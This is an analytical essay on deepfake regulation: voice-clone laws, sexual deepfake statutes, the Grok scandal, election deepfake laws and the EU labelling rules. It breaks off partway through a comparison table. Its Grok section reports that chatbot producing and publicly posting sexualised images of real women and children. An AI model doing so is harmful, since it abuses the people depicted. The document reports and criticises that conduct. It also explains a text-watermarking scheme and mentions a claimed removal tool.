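| "Heart on My Sleeve", April 2023 | Streaming services remove it after about 2 weeks | ELVIS Act after 352 days; no federal act after more than 3 years |
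| Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | FCC chairwoman proposes a ruling after 10 days | FCC ruling after 18 days |
| Sora 2, September 2025 | OpenAI and Cranston's joint statement after 20 days | None directly |
| Seedance 2.0, February 2026 | ByteDance promises safeguards within days | None directly |

Performers and labels had something to fear once AI outputs were realistic enough for people to recognise the performer or for a client to accept the substitute. A voice clone that no fan recognised could not compete with the singer, and a video model that produced blurred faces would not have worried an actor. But outputs did not have to reach the indistinguishability threshold, because in several of these cases people knew that AI was involved.

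Organised performers and labels had more influence on what the rules say. Both the ELVIS Act and the federal bill let labels as well as artists take legal action, which has nothing to do with how realistic a clone is. Tennessee's music industry also helps explain why the state acted before others where listeners heard the same song. Lobbying by this concentrated local industry is a better explanation than a local jump in realism, although the governor and legislators may have wanted to help country musicians without much persuading.

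Criminals clone ordinary people's voices to impersonate relatives in distress, and these frauds depend on realism more than a novelty song does. If realism drove new law, the victims should have received specific protection at least as soon as performers did. Yet the Federal Trade Commission proposed a rule against impersonating individuals in February 2024 and had not adopted it when the ELVIS Act took effect that July. This suggests that new law depends more on how organised the victims are than on realism. The evidence is not decisive, because fraud was already a crime, so its victims needed a new statute less than singers did.

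Organised support wasn't enough either. The NO FAKES Act has the support of actors, record labels, several technology companies and a unanimous committee, but one senator could still block it on the floor. The FCC was able to act because its five commissioners agreed and Congress had left a word undefined in a 1991 law. In the next dispute over a cloned voice, a forecaster would do well to look for a similarly undefined word in existing law before estimating how angry people are.

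## Sexual deepfakes

By 9 January 2026, 46 US states had laws on sexual deepfakes and 28 had laws on political ones, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. Some of the most important laws on sexual fakes apply only to images that look real. This seems to support the threshold claim, but Congress passed the first of these laws in 1996, when nobody could make a convincing person entirely by computer.

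### A ban ahead of the technology

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended a US ban on sexual images of children. According to FIRE's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Act covered any picture, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct. It therefore applied to pictures of children who did not exist and films with young-looking adult actors. A separate part of the Act banned altered pictures of real children.

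Congress stated in the Act that new imaging technology could produce pictures an unsuspecting viewer couldn't tell from photographs of real children. This was plausible for altered photographs but closer to a prediction for people made entirely by computer, since even film studios couldn't yet make a convincing human that way.

The Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" wording in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Cato Institute describes the decision as reaffirming that child pornography is illegal because making it abuses actual children. An image made entirely by computer involves no such abuse. The government had argued that once fakes became good enough, prosecutors could not prove that any picture showed a real child. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered for the majority that the state may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The law's provision on altered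 pictures of actual children stayed in force because nobody had challenged it, as Aronson (2002) noted in *The Supreme Court Strikes Down a “Virtual” Child Porn Law*.

Two other justices gave more weight to realism. Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought a narrower ban might be acceptable if technology ever made the existing law impossible to enforce. He noted that defendants had claimed their images were computer-made, but the government had not shown that the claim had worked. Sandra Day O'Connor would have upheld the ban on computer-made images by reading "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from".

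Congress adopted a similar test a year later in the PROTECT Act of 2003. The law covers a computer-made image that is "indistinguishable" from one of a minor, meaning an ordinary viewer would conclude that it showed an actual child. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, though another section of the law bans some obscene ones.

The 1996 Act is a good counterexample to the weak form of the threshold claim because it came before the technology produced convincing images. It is a limited test, though, because people already condemned sexual images of children for the abuse behind real ones. Congress was extending an old prohibition and didn't need a new backlash. This suggests that legislators can act well ahead of a technology when its likely output resembles something they have already banned.

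### "Indistinguishable" and "realistic"

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, the first US federal law against publishing sexual deepfakes of adults, again uses the word "indistinguishable". It applies to a "digital forgery". U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 12* defines this as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one.

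The legal test differs from the similar-sounding indistinguishability threshold that researchers measure. It depends on one imagined viewer, although the portrait experiments by Kim and colleagues showed that actual viewers vary a great deal. A court also has no set of genuine images to compare the fake with, so it can't calculate a false-alarm rate or a d'. Jurors could call an image indistinguishable even though most people in an experiment would recognize it as fake.

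The EU ban on nudification tools sets a lower standard of realism. It covers "realistic" material, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the person's face, voice or body must appear in a credible, lifelike way. The setting can be absurd. The body also doesn't have to match the victim's real one, since nudification software has to invent the parts that clothes covered. The ban excludes cartoonish and physically impossible bodies. It also applies to audio, whereas the American definition covers only visual depictions.

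Some laws have no realism test. Virginia's 2019 law on fake intimate images requires that the person shown be recognisable from their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature, a standard that a clumsy composite can meet.

| Law | How real the image must look | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Child Pornography Prevention Act, 1996 | It "appears to be" of a minor | Very little, which contributed to the Court's objection |
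| PROTECT Act, 2003 | An ordinary viewer would think it showed an actual minor | Drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings |
| Virginia, 2019 | No set level, but the person must be recognisable | Images that nobody can connect with a real person |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | "Indistinguishable" from an authentic image, to a reasonable person | Crude fakes and possibly labelled ones |
| EU ban, 2026 | The person appears in a credible, lifelike way | Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies |

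The most troubling omission in the American definition is that it doesn't mention labels. Someone who prints "AI-generated" across a fake nude could argue that a reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole, would know it wasn't authentic. A court might reject this argument, since the words don't change how the body looks. But if it succeeded, the law would not cover conduct that Kugler and Pace found people condemn with or without a label.

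A realism test in a statute is weak evidence that realism provoked the law, because legislators may include one to help protect the law against free-speech objections. Congress chose the 2003 wording after the Supreme Court rejected a broader one. The European Parliament and Council list the restriction to realistic depictions among their reasons for considering the ban a justified limit on free expression.

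### From face swaps to a federal law

In late 2017 a Reddit user calling himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped onto other women's bodies. Samantha Cole, who broke the story for the technology site Motherboard that December, thought the videos were believable at a glance but unlikely to fool anyone who looked closely. Reddit closed the forum devoted to them in February 2018. US senators considered their first bills mentioning deepfakes the same year.

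Virginia and California passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019. Virginia made it a crime to share the images, and California let the people depicted sue. No detection experiment from the time shows how convincing the typical face swap was. But if Cole's description was fair, both states also acted before deepfakes reached the indistinguishability threshold, and recognisable faces seem to have been enough to prompt the laws.

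Face swaps still took some patience to make, but DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, could make a fake nude from a single photograph of a woman. Its creator withdrew it within days of the first press coverage, but others soon offered replacements. In September 2023, families in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had been passing around fake nudes of more than twenty local girls, and schools in New Jersey and Texas had similar cases that autumn. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues report in *It Takes a Forum* (2026) that students at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have used nudification tools on classmates since 2023.

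The first face swaps mostly showed celebrities, who had many published pictures to copy. In these later cases, one photograph online was enough to put a schoolgirl at risk, and her classmates needed no technical skill. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, attributes the spread of the tools to technical progress that made them simple enough for children to use. Making the tools easier to use is different from making the pictures more lifelike, although the two often happen together.

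Fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024. One post drew more than 45 million views before the platform removed it, and X temporarily blocked searches for her name. News reports identified the images as AI-generated almost immediately, so the outrage didn't depend on people believing they were real. Swift's fame brought the issue wide publicity, but a school case has a clearer link to the federal Take It Down Act. My Privacy Blog's *The Take It Down Act* traces the bill to a 2023 incident in Aledo, Texas, where a student made fake nudes from innocent photographs of classmates and posted them on Snapchat. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the bill in June 2024.

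The Senate passed the Take It Down Act unanimously in February 2025, the House of Representatives passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. Senator Ted Cruz, who sponsored the Act, later blocked the NO FAKES Act on free-speech grounds. The Take It Down Act also restricts speech, but it covers a much narrower category of speech, which few people defend.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act bans publishing intimate images without consent, whether authentic or computer-made, as The National Law Review's *U.S. Enacts Take It Down Act* explains. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not ban making a fake and keeping it private, or supplying the software to make one. It also gives victims no express right to sue, according to NAAG's *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. A 2022 law lets people sue over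 authentic images, but courts haven't settled whether it covers fakes. The new act could hurt victims' chances because it treats authentic images and forgeries as different offences, and a court might infer that Congress meant the right to sue to cover only authentic images.

States adopted laws on sexual deepfakes fastest in 2025. Ballotpedia reports that the number of states with such laws rose from 32 in January to 45 in July, and then to 46 by January 2026. Only 18 of those 46 states had laws addressing both abuse images of children and intimate images of adults. Fichtner and Strader (2026), in *Criminalizing Deepfakes*, examined 89 deepfake laws, including laws on elections and fraud, that 41 states passed between January 2018 and May 2025. They found bipartisan sponsorship but large differences in definitions.

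### What Grok allowed

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have it alter a photograph of a real person by typing a few words, as Vergnolle (2026) recounts in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. People used it to undress women and children, to put children in sexual poses and sometimes to show them being hurt. Users could make such a request in a public reply to somebody's post, and Grok would publish the result in the same conversation, where the victim and her followers could see it.

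Vergnolle says that Grok generated at least 23,000 abuse images of children. The number comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December 2025. Software sorted the sample, and staff checked the images that seemed to show children. They found 101 sexualised images of children, about 0.5 percent of the sample, which scales up to roughly 23,000. The group used the same method to estimate a total of three million sexualised images of people of all ages.

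The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, so "at least" is too strong. The group also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, so some of the 23,000 may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Because it didn't examine users' requests, it couldn't tell how many images were altered photographs of real people and how many Grok had invented. *The New York Times* reached a lower figure of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, which is still an enormous amount for such a short period.

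X had done little to prepare for this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". According to one press account, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

Regulators first used existing laws. Italy's data protection authority issued a warning by 8 January, and the European Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act later that month. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began examining whether X had a lawful basis for processing people's photographs and whether it had assessed the risks beforehand. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* stresses that this approach treats a fake nude as a misuse of personal data as well as harmful content.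 Britain's data regulator opened a similar case, and its communications regulator, Ofcom, also investigated, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Governments in India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Japan and the Philippines investigated, demanded removals or temporarily blocked Grok.

These responses took days or weeks because the legal powers already existed, as they did for the American ruling on robocalls. Reaching a decision has taken far longer, and the Commission's case against X was still open in early December 2026.

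### More realistic, or just easier?

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) is the best evidence against the threshold claim, which would explain the Grok outcry by a jump in quality that made fakes convincing around the end of 2025. The paper covers customised image generators that anyone could download from a large public repository. By the end of 2024, the repository held more than 34,000 generators that users had tagged as depicting a celebrity, and people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. In a closer analysis of about 2,000 such generators from two repositories, 96 percent targeted women.

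Someone with a good home computer could quickly make a customised generator from a small set of pictures. The "celebrities" included at least one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues found that almost all the tagged generators were meant to produce photorealistic images. So anyone with modest skills could already target a particular woman a year before the Grok affair, but no comparable crisis followed.

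The study doesn't measure realism directly, because Hawkins and colleagues chose for ethical reasons not to generate images and relied on labels and descriptions instead. One finding may even support the threshold claim. Uploads of celebrity generators jumped in August 2024, the month a developer released a new base model that others could customise. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the model brought new capabilities. Better pictures could have attracted more people to make deepfakes, but the model was also cheap to customise, and the upload figures don't show how far either advantage explains the jump.

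In August 2025, xAI gave Grok's video generator a "spicy" mode, and a reporter for The Verge found that it would produce topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. This drew criticism, but far less than the reaction in January. *The New York Times* counted about 300,000 Grok images on X in the nine days before 31 December and 4.4 million in the nine days after. The rise began when Musk posted an edited picture of himself in a bikini. Publicity for an easy feature explains such an abrupt rise much better than a gradual gain in realism does.

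Grok's output was also not unusually hard to detect in the one available test, where Shykula and colleagues found that viewers caught its video clips most often. The clips showed people talking, so the result may not apply to edited photographs. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of Grok's edits from December 2025 with those from earlier tools.

Grok users didn't have to find a disreputable website, pay for credits or install anything, and their pictures reached an audience without a separate decision to share them. This automatic publication probably mattered most for regulation, because it let officials see the harm for themselves. The fakes had to be realistic enough to humiliate, but other tools had achieved that long before Grok.

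### How the EU ban became law

The Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, mainly to simplify the law and delay parts of it. The European Parliament later added the ban, mostly at the urging of the liberal Renew Europe group, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Council and Parliament Agree to Ease AI Red Tape*. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits the scandal and a coalition of 57 members for a deal between political groups on 11 March 2026.

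The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament adopted the package in its final vote on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole package, so the abstentions don't show that they doubted the ban, and the earlier vote of 569 to 45 is an equally poor measure of support for it. The law was final on 8 July and came into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

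About six months passed between the January outcry and a finished law, whereas the original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Legislators saved a great deal of time by using a bill already in progress. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, calls the ban rushed and says legislators should have used the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. If they had, the ban might well have arrived later. This criticism is some of the clearest evidence that the available bill determined the date.

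Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law or just better enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, support the ban because the DSA mainly concerns how images spread on platforms. This is a good argument for covering small nudification sites, whose business is making the images. For Grok, the DSA seems sufficient as written, and the unfinished investigation is a reason to doubt the Commission's speed more than its powers.

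The ban applies to providers of systems whose purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also applies to providers of general tools such as Grok if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A company that releases an open model isn't automatically responsible for everything others do with it. Köver says that someone who removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system.

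### Gaps in scope and enforcement

Partly nude images fall outside the ban if they show no intimate parts or explicit sexual activity. Many of the Grok pictures put women in bikinis, so the ban would not cover much of what caused the outcry. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* mentions fake pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie as a recent example of the problem, but the ban might not cover those either.

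The rules for users are also narrow. They apply to a "deployer" who sets out to make the forbidden material, and the AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would instead fall under national criminal law. Britain targets suppliers more directly, with criminal offences for making or supplying nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) advises the police on these offences.

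National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the EU ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban began to apply, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Starting with large companies is sensible because they have more to lose than anonymous website operators. But the Commission's guidelines on applying the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

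NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites remained accessible in the EU the next day. One day is too short to judge a law, but the figure is a useful baseline. A forecaster could ask how many of those ten sites will still be reachable on 2 December 2027, counting copies that reopen under new names.

Closing websites would also have little effect on more skilled users. Medeiros and colleagues analysed about 360,000 posts on two internet forums from June to November 2025. They found links to 54 commercial nudification apps on one forum, while on the other, experienced users helped newcomers make images themselves. Many participants knew about the laws but were not worried by them. The posts predate the EU ban, which covers some suppliers that earlier laws missed. It is less clear whether the ban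 covers people who only give advice, because it applies to AI systems.

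## Election deepfakes and labelling rules

The legislators who passed the first laws on election deepfakes, in 2019, were responding mostly to harm they expected. They could not name an American election that a deepfake had affected, while legislators who restricted sexual deepfakes could point to victims.

A slowed video of Nancy Pelosi, made without AI, helped their case more than any other fake. Its maker slowed a speech from May 2019 to about three-quarters speed and corrected the pitch so that her voice didn't drop. Journalists soon exposed it by comparing it with the original footage. YouTube removed the video, while Facebook left it up but showed it to fewer people. On 13 June the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on manipulated media. Its chairman, Adam Schiff, was already worried about deepfakes and had asked the intelligence agencies about them the year before, but the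 video added urgency.

California's AB 730 applies to intentionally manipulated recordings that a reasonable person would wrongly take for authentic, including both crude edits and AI fakes. Texas also passed a law in 2019, but the bill was already nearly through when the Pelosi video appeared, only days before the legislative session ended on 27 May, so the legislators must have had reasons other than the video.

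### How the state laws spread

Few states followed until image generators and voice cloning were widely available. Goldberg (2025), in *To Craft Effective State Laws on Deepfakes and Elections, Mind the Details*, counts four states that passed labelling laws for political deepfakes before 2024 and sixteen that did so in 2024, the year of the fake Biden robocall. By June 2026, 31 states had election-deepfake laws, and 28 of them required disclosure, according to the Kansas Press Association. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited some deepfakes outright. Federal law did not yet regulate deepfakes in political advertisements, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

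Louisiana and Maryland both passed laws in 2026 that treat labels differently. In Louisiana, a campaign may run a fabricated video of a state or local candidate if it carries a clear warning. Omitting the warning can bring up to two years in prison if the video damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters. The rule doesn't cover videos of federal candidates. In Maryland, a label doesn't make a prohibited deepfake lawful. However, prosecutors must prove that someone knowingly or recklessly used the deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing a vote. They must also prove actual or intended harm to a voter, a potential voter or a ballot petition, and the law does not define harm.

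Louisiana's legislature passed two bills in 2024, but the governor vetoed both for fear of infringing free speech. Without the vetoes, the state might have had a law two years sooner. A forecaster who looked only at legislative votes would have wrongly predicted that both bills would become law.

### What legislators said they feared

The most detailed evidence of legislators' reasons comes from *States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (Goldberg, 2025), which analysed 25 committee hearings on ten state bills that all became law by April 2024. In the testimony, legislators worried about three kinds of risk: threats to election security, including foreign interference; damage to their own reputations; and, most of all, voters losing access to reliable information.

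Some of the testimony comes close to the threshold claim. Senator Bryan Hughes of Texas told a committee in 2019 that newer technology "could make it almost impossible" for voters to judge what was reliable. Noah Arbit, a Michigan representative, warned in 2023 of a world "where we cannot distinguish fact from fiction". Both were describing fakes they expected more than fakes they had seen, so their remarks support the threshold claim only if it includes realism that people expect but have not yet seen.

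Legislators also cited past incidents. Ilana Rubel, a representative in Idaho, said that manipulated media had targeted her co-sponsor in his last race. But she also warned colleagues about future deepfakes, saying one "could happen to anybody on this committee". Goldberg identified themes but didn't count how often legislators mentioned realism, incidents or future dangers, so the study can't establish which reason was most common. It also covers only bills that passed, and legislators may have heard the same warnings about bills that failed.

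In speeches, legislators talked mostly about voters, but Goldberg found that the laws themselves mainly protect candidates' reputations. Every state in the study with civil penalties lets candidates sue, and in Washington only candidates can. Legislators are themselves candidates, so the likely victims of political deepfakes could write a bill, while victims of sexual deepfakes had to find someone to sponsor one. That may explain why political deepfake laws spread with so little documented harm, and why, as Public Citizen's *Tracker* notes, they had support from both parties in every state that passed one. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for the laws, also makes the standard argument for acting early, that someone could release a fake hours before an election, with no time to debunk it.

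The laws may not help much in that situation. A candidate would need a court order quickly, before the sides exchange evidence, but several states require proof of what the maker intended. Goldberg points out that after the Biden robocalls, a court took three months to hear a request for such an order, even though the consultant behind the calls had publicly admitted his motive. Many of the state laws apply only in the last 30 to 90 days of a campaign.

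### Evidence from elections

Reviews of the 2024 elections found much less damage than many people had predicted. In December 2024, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published an analysis with the Knight First Amendment Institute of 78 uses of AI in elections around the world, drawn from a collection by WIRED. Half involved no attempt to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that content similar to the deceptive cases would usually have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that the demand for misleading material matters more than the tools used to make it.

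One reply is that a lack of proven harm is weak evidence of safety. WIRED could list only the cases that somebody noticed, so it may have missed fakes that circulated in private messages or small local races. Goldberg is particularly concerned about local elections, where there may be no newspaper left to correct a fake. Even when a fake is widely known, its effect on votes is hard to measure. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fabricated recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, but nobody has established how many voters the recording influenced.

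This reply is a good answer to the claim that deepfakes have changed no votes, but a weaker defence of the original predictions that fakes would visibly disrupt national elections. Dozens of countries voted in 2024, and disruption on that scale would have been hard to miss.

AI use was far more common in the 2026 US midterm campaign, though deception was not necessarily more common. According to the Kansas Press Association, by early September the Wesleyan Media Project had found at least 164 political advertisements that campaigns or their allies had made or enhanced with AI, and nearly $80 million had been spent on airing them. About seven in ten carried no disclosure. The count includes harmless uses and doesn't show how many advertisements broke a law or misled anyone. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* mentions videos of Spencer Pratt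 saving Los Angeles as Batman, which nobody would take for news footage. It also mentions a fake that showed Representative Thomas Massie in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen, which could hurt him through ridicule even if few viewers believed it.

Roughly ten more states passed laws after the reassuring reviews of 2024. Either their legislators found the reply to those reviews persuasive, or the evidence of harm had little influence on their decision. The second explanation seems more likely to me here than it would for most laws, because legislators themselves stand to benefit, but no researcher has asked them why they voted for the laws.

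### California's laws in court

California replaced its first election deepfake law with a broader one, AB 2839, in September 2024. The new law applied from 120 days before an election to 60 days after it, and also covered fakes of election officials and voting equipment. Goldberg calculates that the periods around a primary, a general election and a special election could together cover almost a whole year.

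Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued immediately. That July he had posted a mock campaign ad that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, and Governor Newsom had said such videos should be illegal. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label in type as large as the largest other text on screen. Kohls argued that the label would fill the screen and ruin the joke.

Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024. He accepted that the state has a compelling interest in fair elections, but found that the law restricted much more speech than that interest could justify, and called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck it down and also rejected a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material. He based the AB 2655 ruling on a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post,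 not on free speech.

MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* reports that a court has blocked Hawaii's law too. These rulings make it risky to assume that an enacted law will stay in force, especially if it covers satire. Many states' laws could still survive, since they cover only paid advertisements or apply for shorter periods.

### General labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies far beyond elections. It requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. People who use AI to make a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for evident satire and art. The Act defines a deepfake partly by whether it would falsely appear authentic, so this duty covers only realistic content. As with the state election laws, though, the idea came early.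 The Commission proposed a disclosure rule for deepfakes in April 2021, well before most people could make a convincing one.

The disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. The marking duty began the same day for new systems, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

China had already taken steps against unmarked AI images by 2023, according to the European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking*. Since September 2025, its rules have required both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, and platforms must check for them. In February 2026, India amended its internet rules to require prominent labels on realistic synthetic media and cut the deadline for platforms to obey official removal orders to three hours. Both countries' rules put more of the work on platforms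 than Article 50 does.

### The dispute over watermarked text

In August 2026 the marking duty itself provoked a backlash. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, announced that new models would watermark their text worldwide. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* reports that many users cancelled their subscriptions and complained online, though it isn't clear how many. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on 14 August, still described the watermark as a feature of future models, so people were objecting to a change they had read about rather than one they had noticed in Claude's writing.

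The main complaint was that watermarking makes prose worse, and whether it does depends on the method. A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. If it gives "grey" a 60 percent chance of coming next and "overcast" 40 percent, it normally uses a random number to pick between them. With Anthropic's watermark, it uses a secret key and the few preceding words instead.

In the simplest scheme of this kind, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the key gives each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1. The model picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability. If "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, and "overcast" has a probability of 0.4 and an r of 0.8, the scores are about 0.32 and 0.57, so the model writes "overcast". Over many such choices, the model still picks "grey" 60 percent of the time, but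 the words it picks tend to have high values of r, whereas r averages 0.5 in other text. Someone with the key can recalculate the values and, given enough words, detect the difference. Anthropic uses Google's SynthID-Text, a related but more elaborate scheme.

The technology writer John Gruber argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026) that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing, and that a writing tool should choose words only to serve its user. On this view, a watermark must make text worse because it sometimes steers the model away from its best word. This is a good argument against schemes that give extra weight to a list of favoured words, but it is much weaker against Anthropic's, because a model without a watermark would also have written "overcast" 40 percent of the time.

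Google's evidence supports the same conclusion. In a test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the share of users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down barely differed between watermarked and unwatermarked answers. Gruber fairly objects that nobody clicks thumbs-down over a slightly inferior synonym, but people who compared answers side by side for Google also saw no difference in quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on marking, conceded that the quality of very short texts can suffer. The drafters therefore set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

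A stronger objection is that readers may misread a watermark, which shows that Claude probably processed a text but not whether Claude invented it or only translated or condensed it. Edwards (2026) notes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that fiction writers feared for their reputations. CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* raises a similar concern for people who write in English as a second language and use AI to polish it.

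Critics sometimes exaggerated this danger. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, wrote that even a corrected comma would leave a mark, although the Act exempts standard editing. But if Claude changes only the punctuation, it has to reproduce the user's own words, which leaves almost nowhere to put a watermark. Stan is more convincing about an oddity in the law. A publisher can run an article that AI wrote entirely without telling readers, as long as a person reviews it and takes editorial responsibility, while Claude's summary of a memo that a person wrote carries a hidden mark.

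Opponents also say the rule burdens honest people while cheats escape it. Lisinska and Castro had already warned in *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep* (2024) that watermarks might not work for some media. A developer, Guillaume Meyer, quickly released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. GeekWire counters that paraphrasing weakens a watermark but rarely erases it if the text is long enough. Even so, anyone who wants to hide their use of AI can choose a model without a watermark.

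The case for the rule is modest. Most people won't bother to remove a mark, so it can help a newspaper or regulator examining a large volume of text. A mark also allows a statistical test with a calculable error rate, whereas older detectors rely on style. Edwards defends Anthropic's approach as a good-faith effort to comply, but doubts the value of labelling duties in general and fears that platforms may come to treat a mark as a sign of deceit.

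Edwards also finds it strange that Google introduced a very similar watermark earlier without a comparable outcry. The technique can't explain the difference in reaction. Readers may have become more hostile to AI writing by 2026, so being identified as an AI user carried more stigma. People may also have resented having no choice, since, as GeekWire points out, Claude's users can't turn the watermark off. Both explanations are guesses, but they suggest that a forecaster should ask who will be stigmatized by a label as well as who will benefit from it.

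The backlash didn't stop the rule. By November, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed watermarks for models released before August as well as new ones. In October, OpenAI had announced a narrower plan to watermark ChatGPT's text in the EU and let developers elsewhere opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Anthropic's text detector was still open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and universities, so a freelance writer accused by a client of using Claude couldn't run the test.

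## Whether realism predicted regulation across the cases

The strong form of the threshold claim predicts that a statute will follow a jump in realism within a stated period. The table below tests this on 18 episodes, using 24 months as the period. An episode has a jump in realism if new equipment or software had made that kind of output clearly more lifelike in the previous three years or so. The other yes-or-no columns mean:

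- Victim: the complaint concerned identifiable people who lost something.
- Sex or children: the complaint concerned sexual content or harm to children.
- Legal tool: someone could apply or extend an existing law, or use a bill already in progress. Virginia, for example, amended its law on real intimate images, as Williams (2023), in *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography*, explains.
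- Sponsor: a campaigner, an interest group, a party group or a government department pressed for a rule.
- Blocker: a court, committee, governor or legislator stopped a rule or shelved a complaint, then or later.

A question mark means the realism coding is doubtful. Delays are in calendar months from the trigger to the first statute. A dash means there was no statute or no dated trigger.

| Trigger | Newly possible | Outcome | Months | Realism jump | Victim | Sex or children | Legal tool | Sponsor | Blocker |
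|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberson loses in court, 1902 | Mass-printed portraits in advertisements | New York privacy law | 10 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Composers' side loses in court, 1908 | Music sold as rolls and records | US royalty law | 13 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fugitive's fake Taft photograph, 1912 | Little | Lodge's bill fails | – | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
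| Edison's tone tests, 1915 | Much better records | None | – | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sound films replace cinema musicians, 1927 | Films with recorded sound | No statute | – | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fake Tydings photograph, 1950 | Little | Senate report, no statute | – | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hearings on violent games, 1993 | Games with digitised actors | Industry ratings | – | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
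| No single event, 1996 | Easy alteration of photographs | US ban on images that appear to show minors | – | No? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No single event, 2005 | More detailed game violence | California ban on sales to minors | – | No? | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Campaign over thin models, before 2012 | Quick digital retouching | Israeli labelling law | – | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
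| Celebrity face swaps, 2017 | Moving faces put on other bodies | Virginia law, then California's | 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
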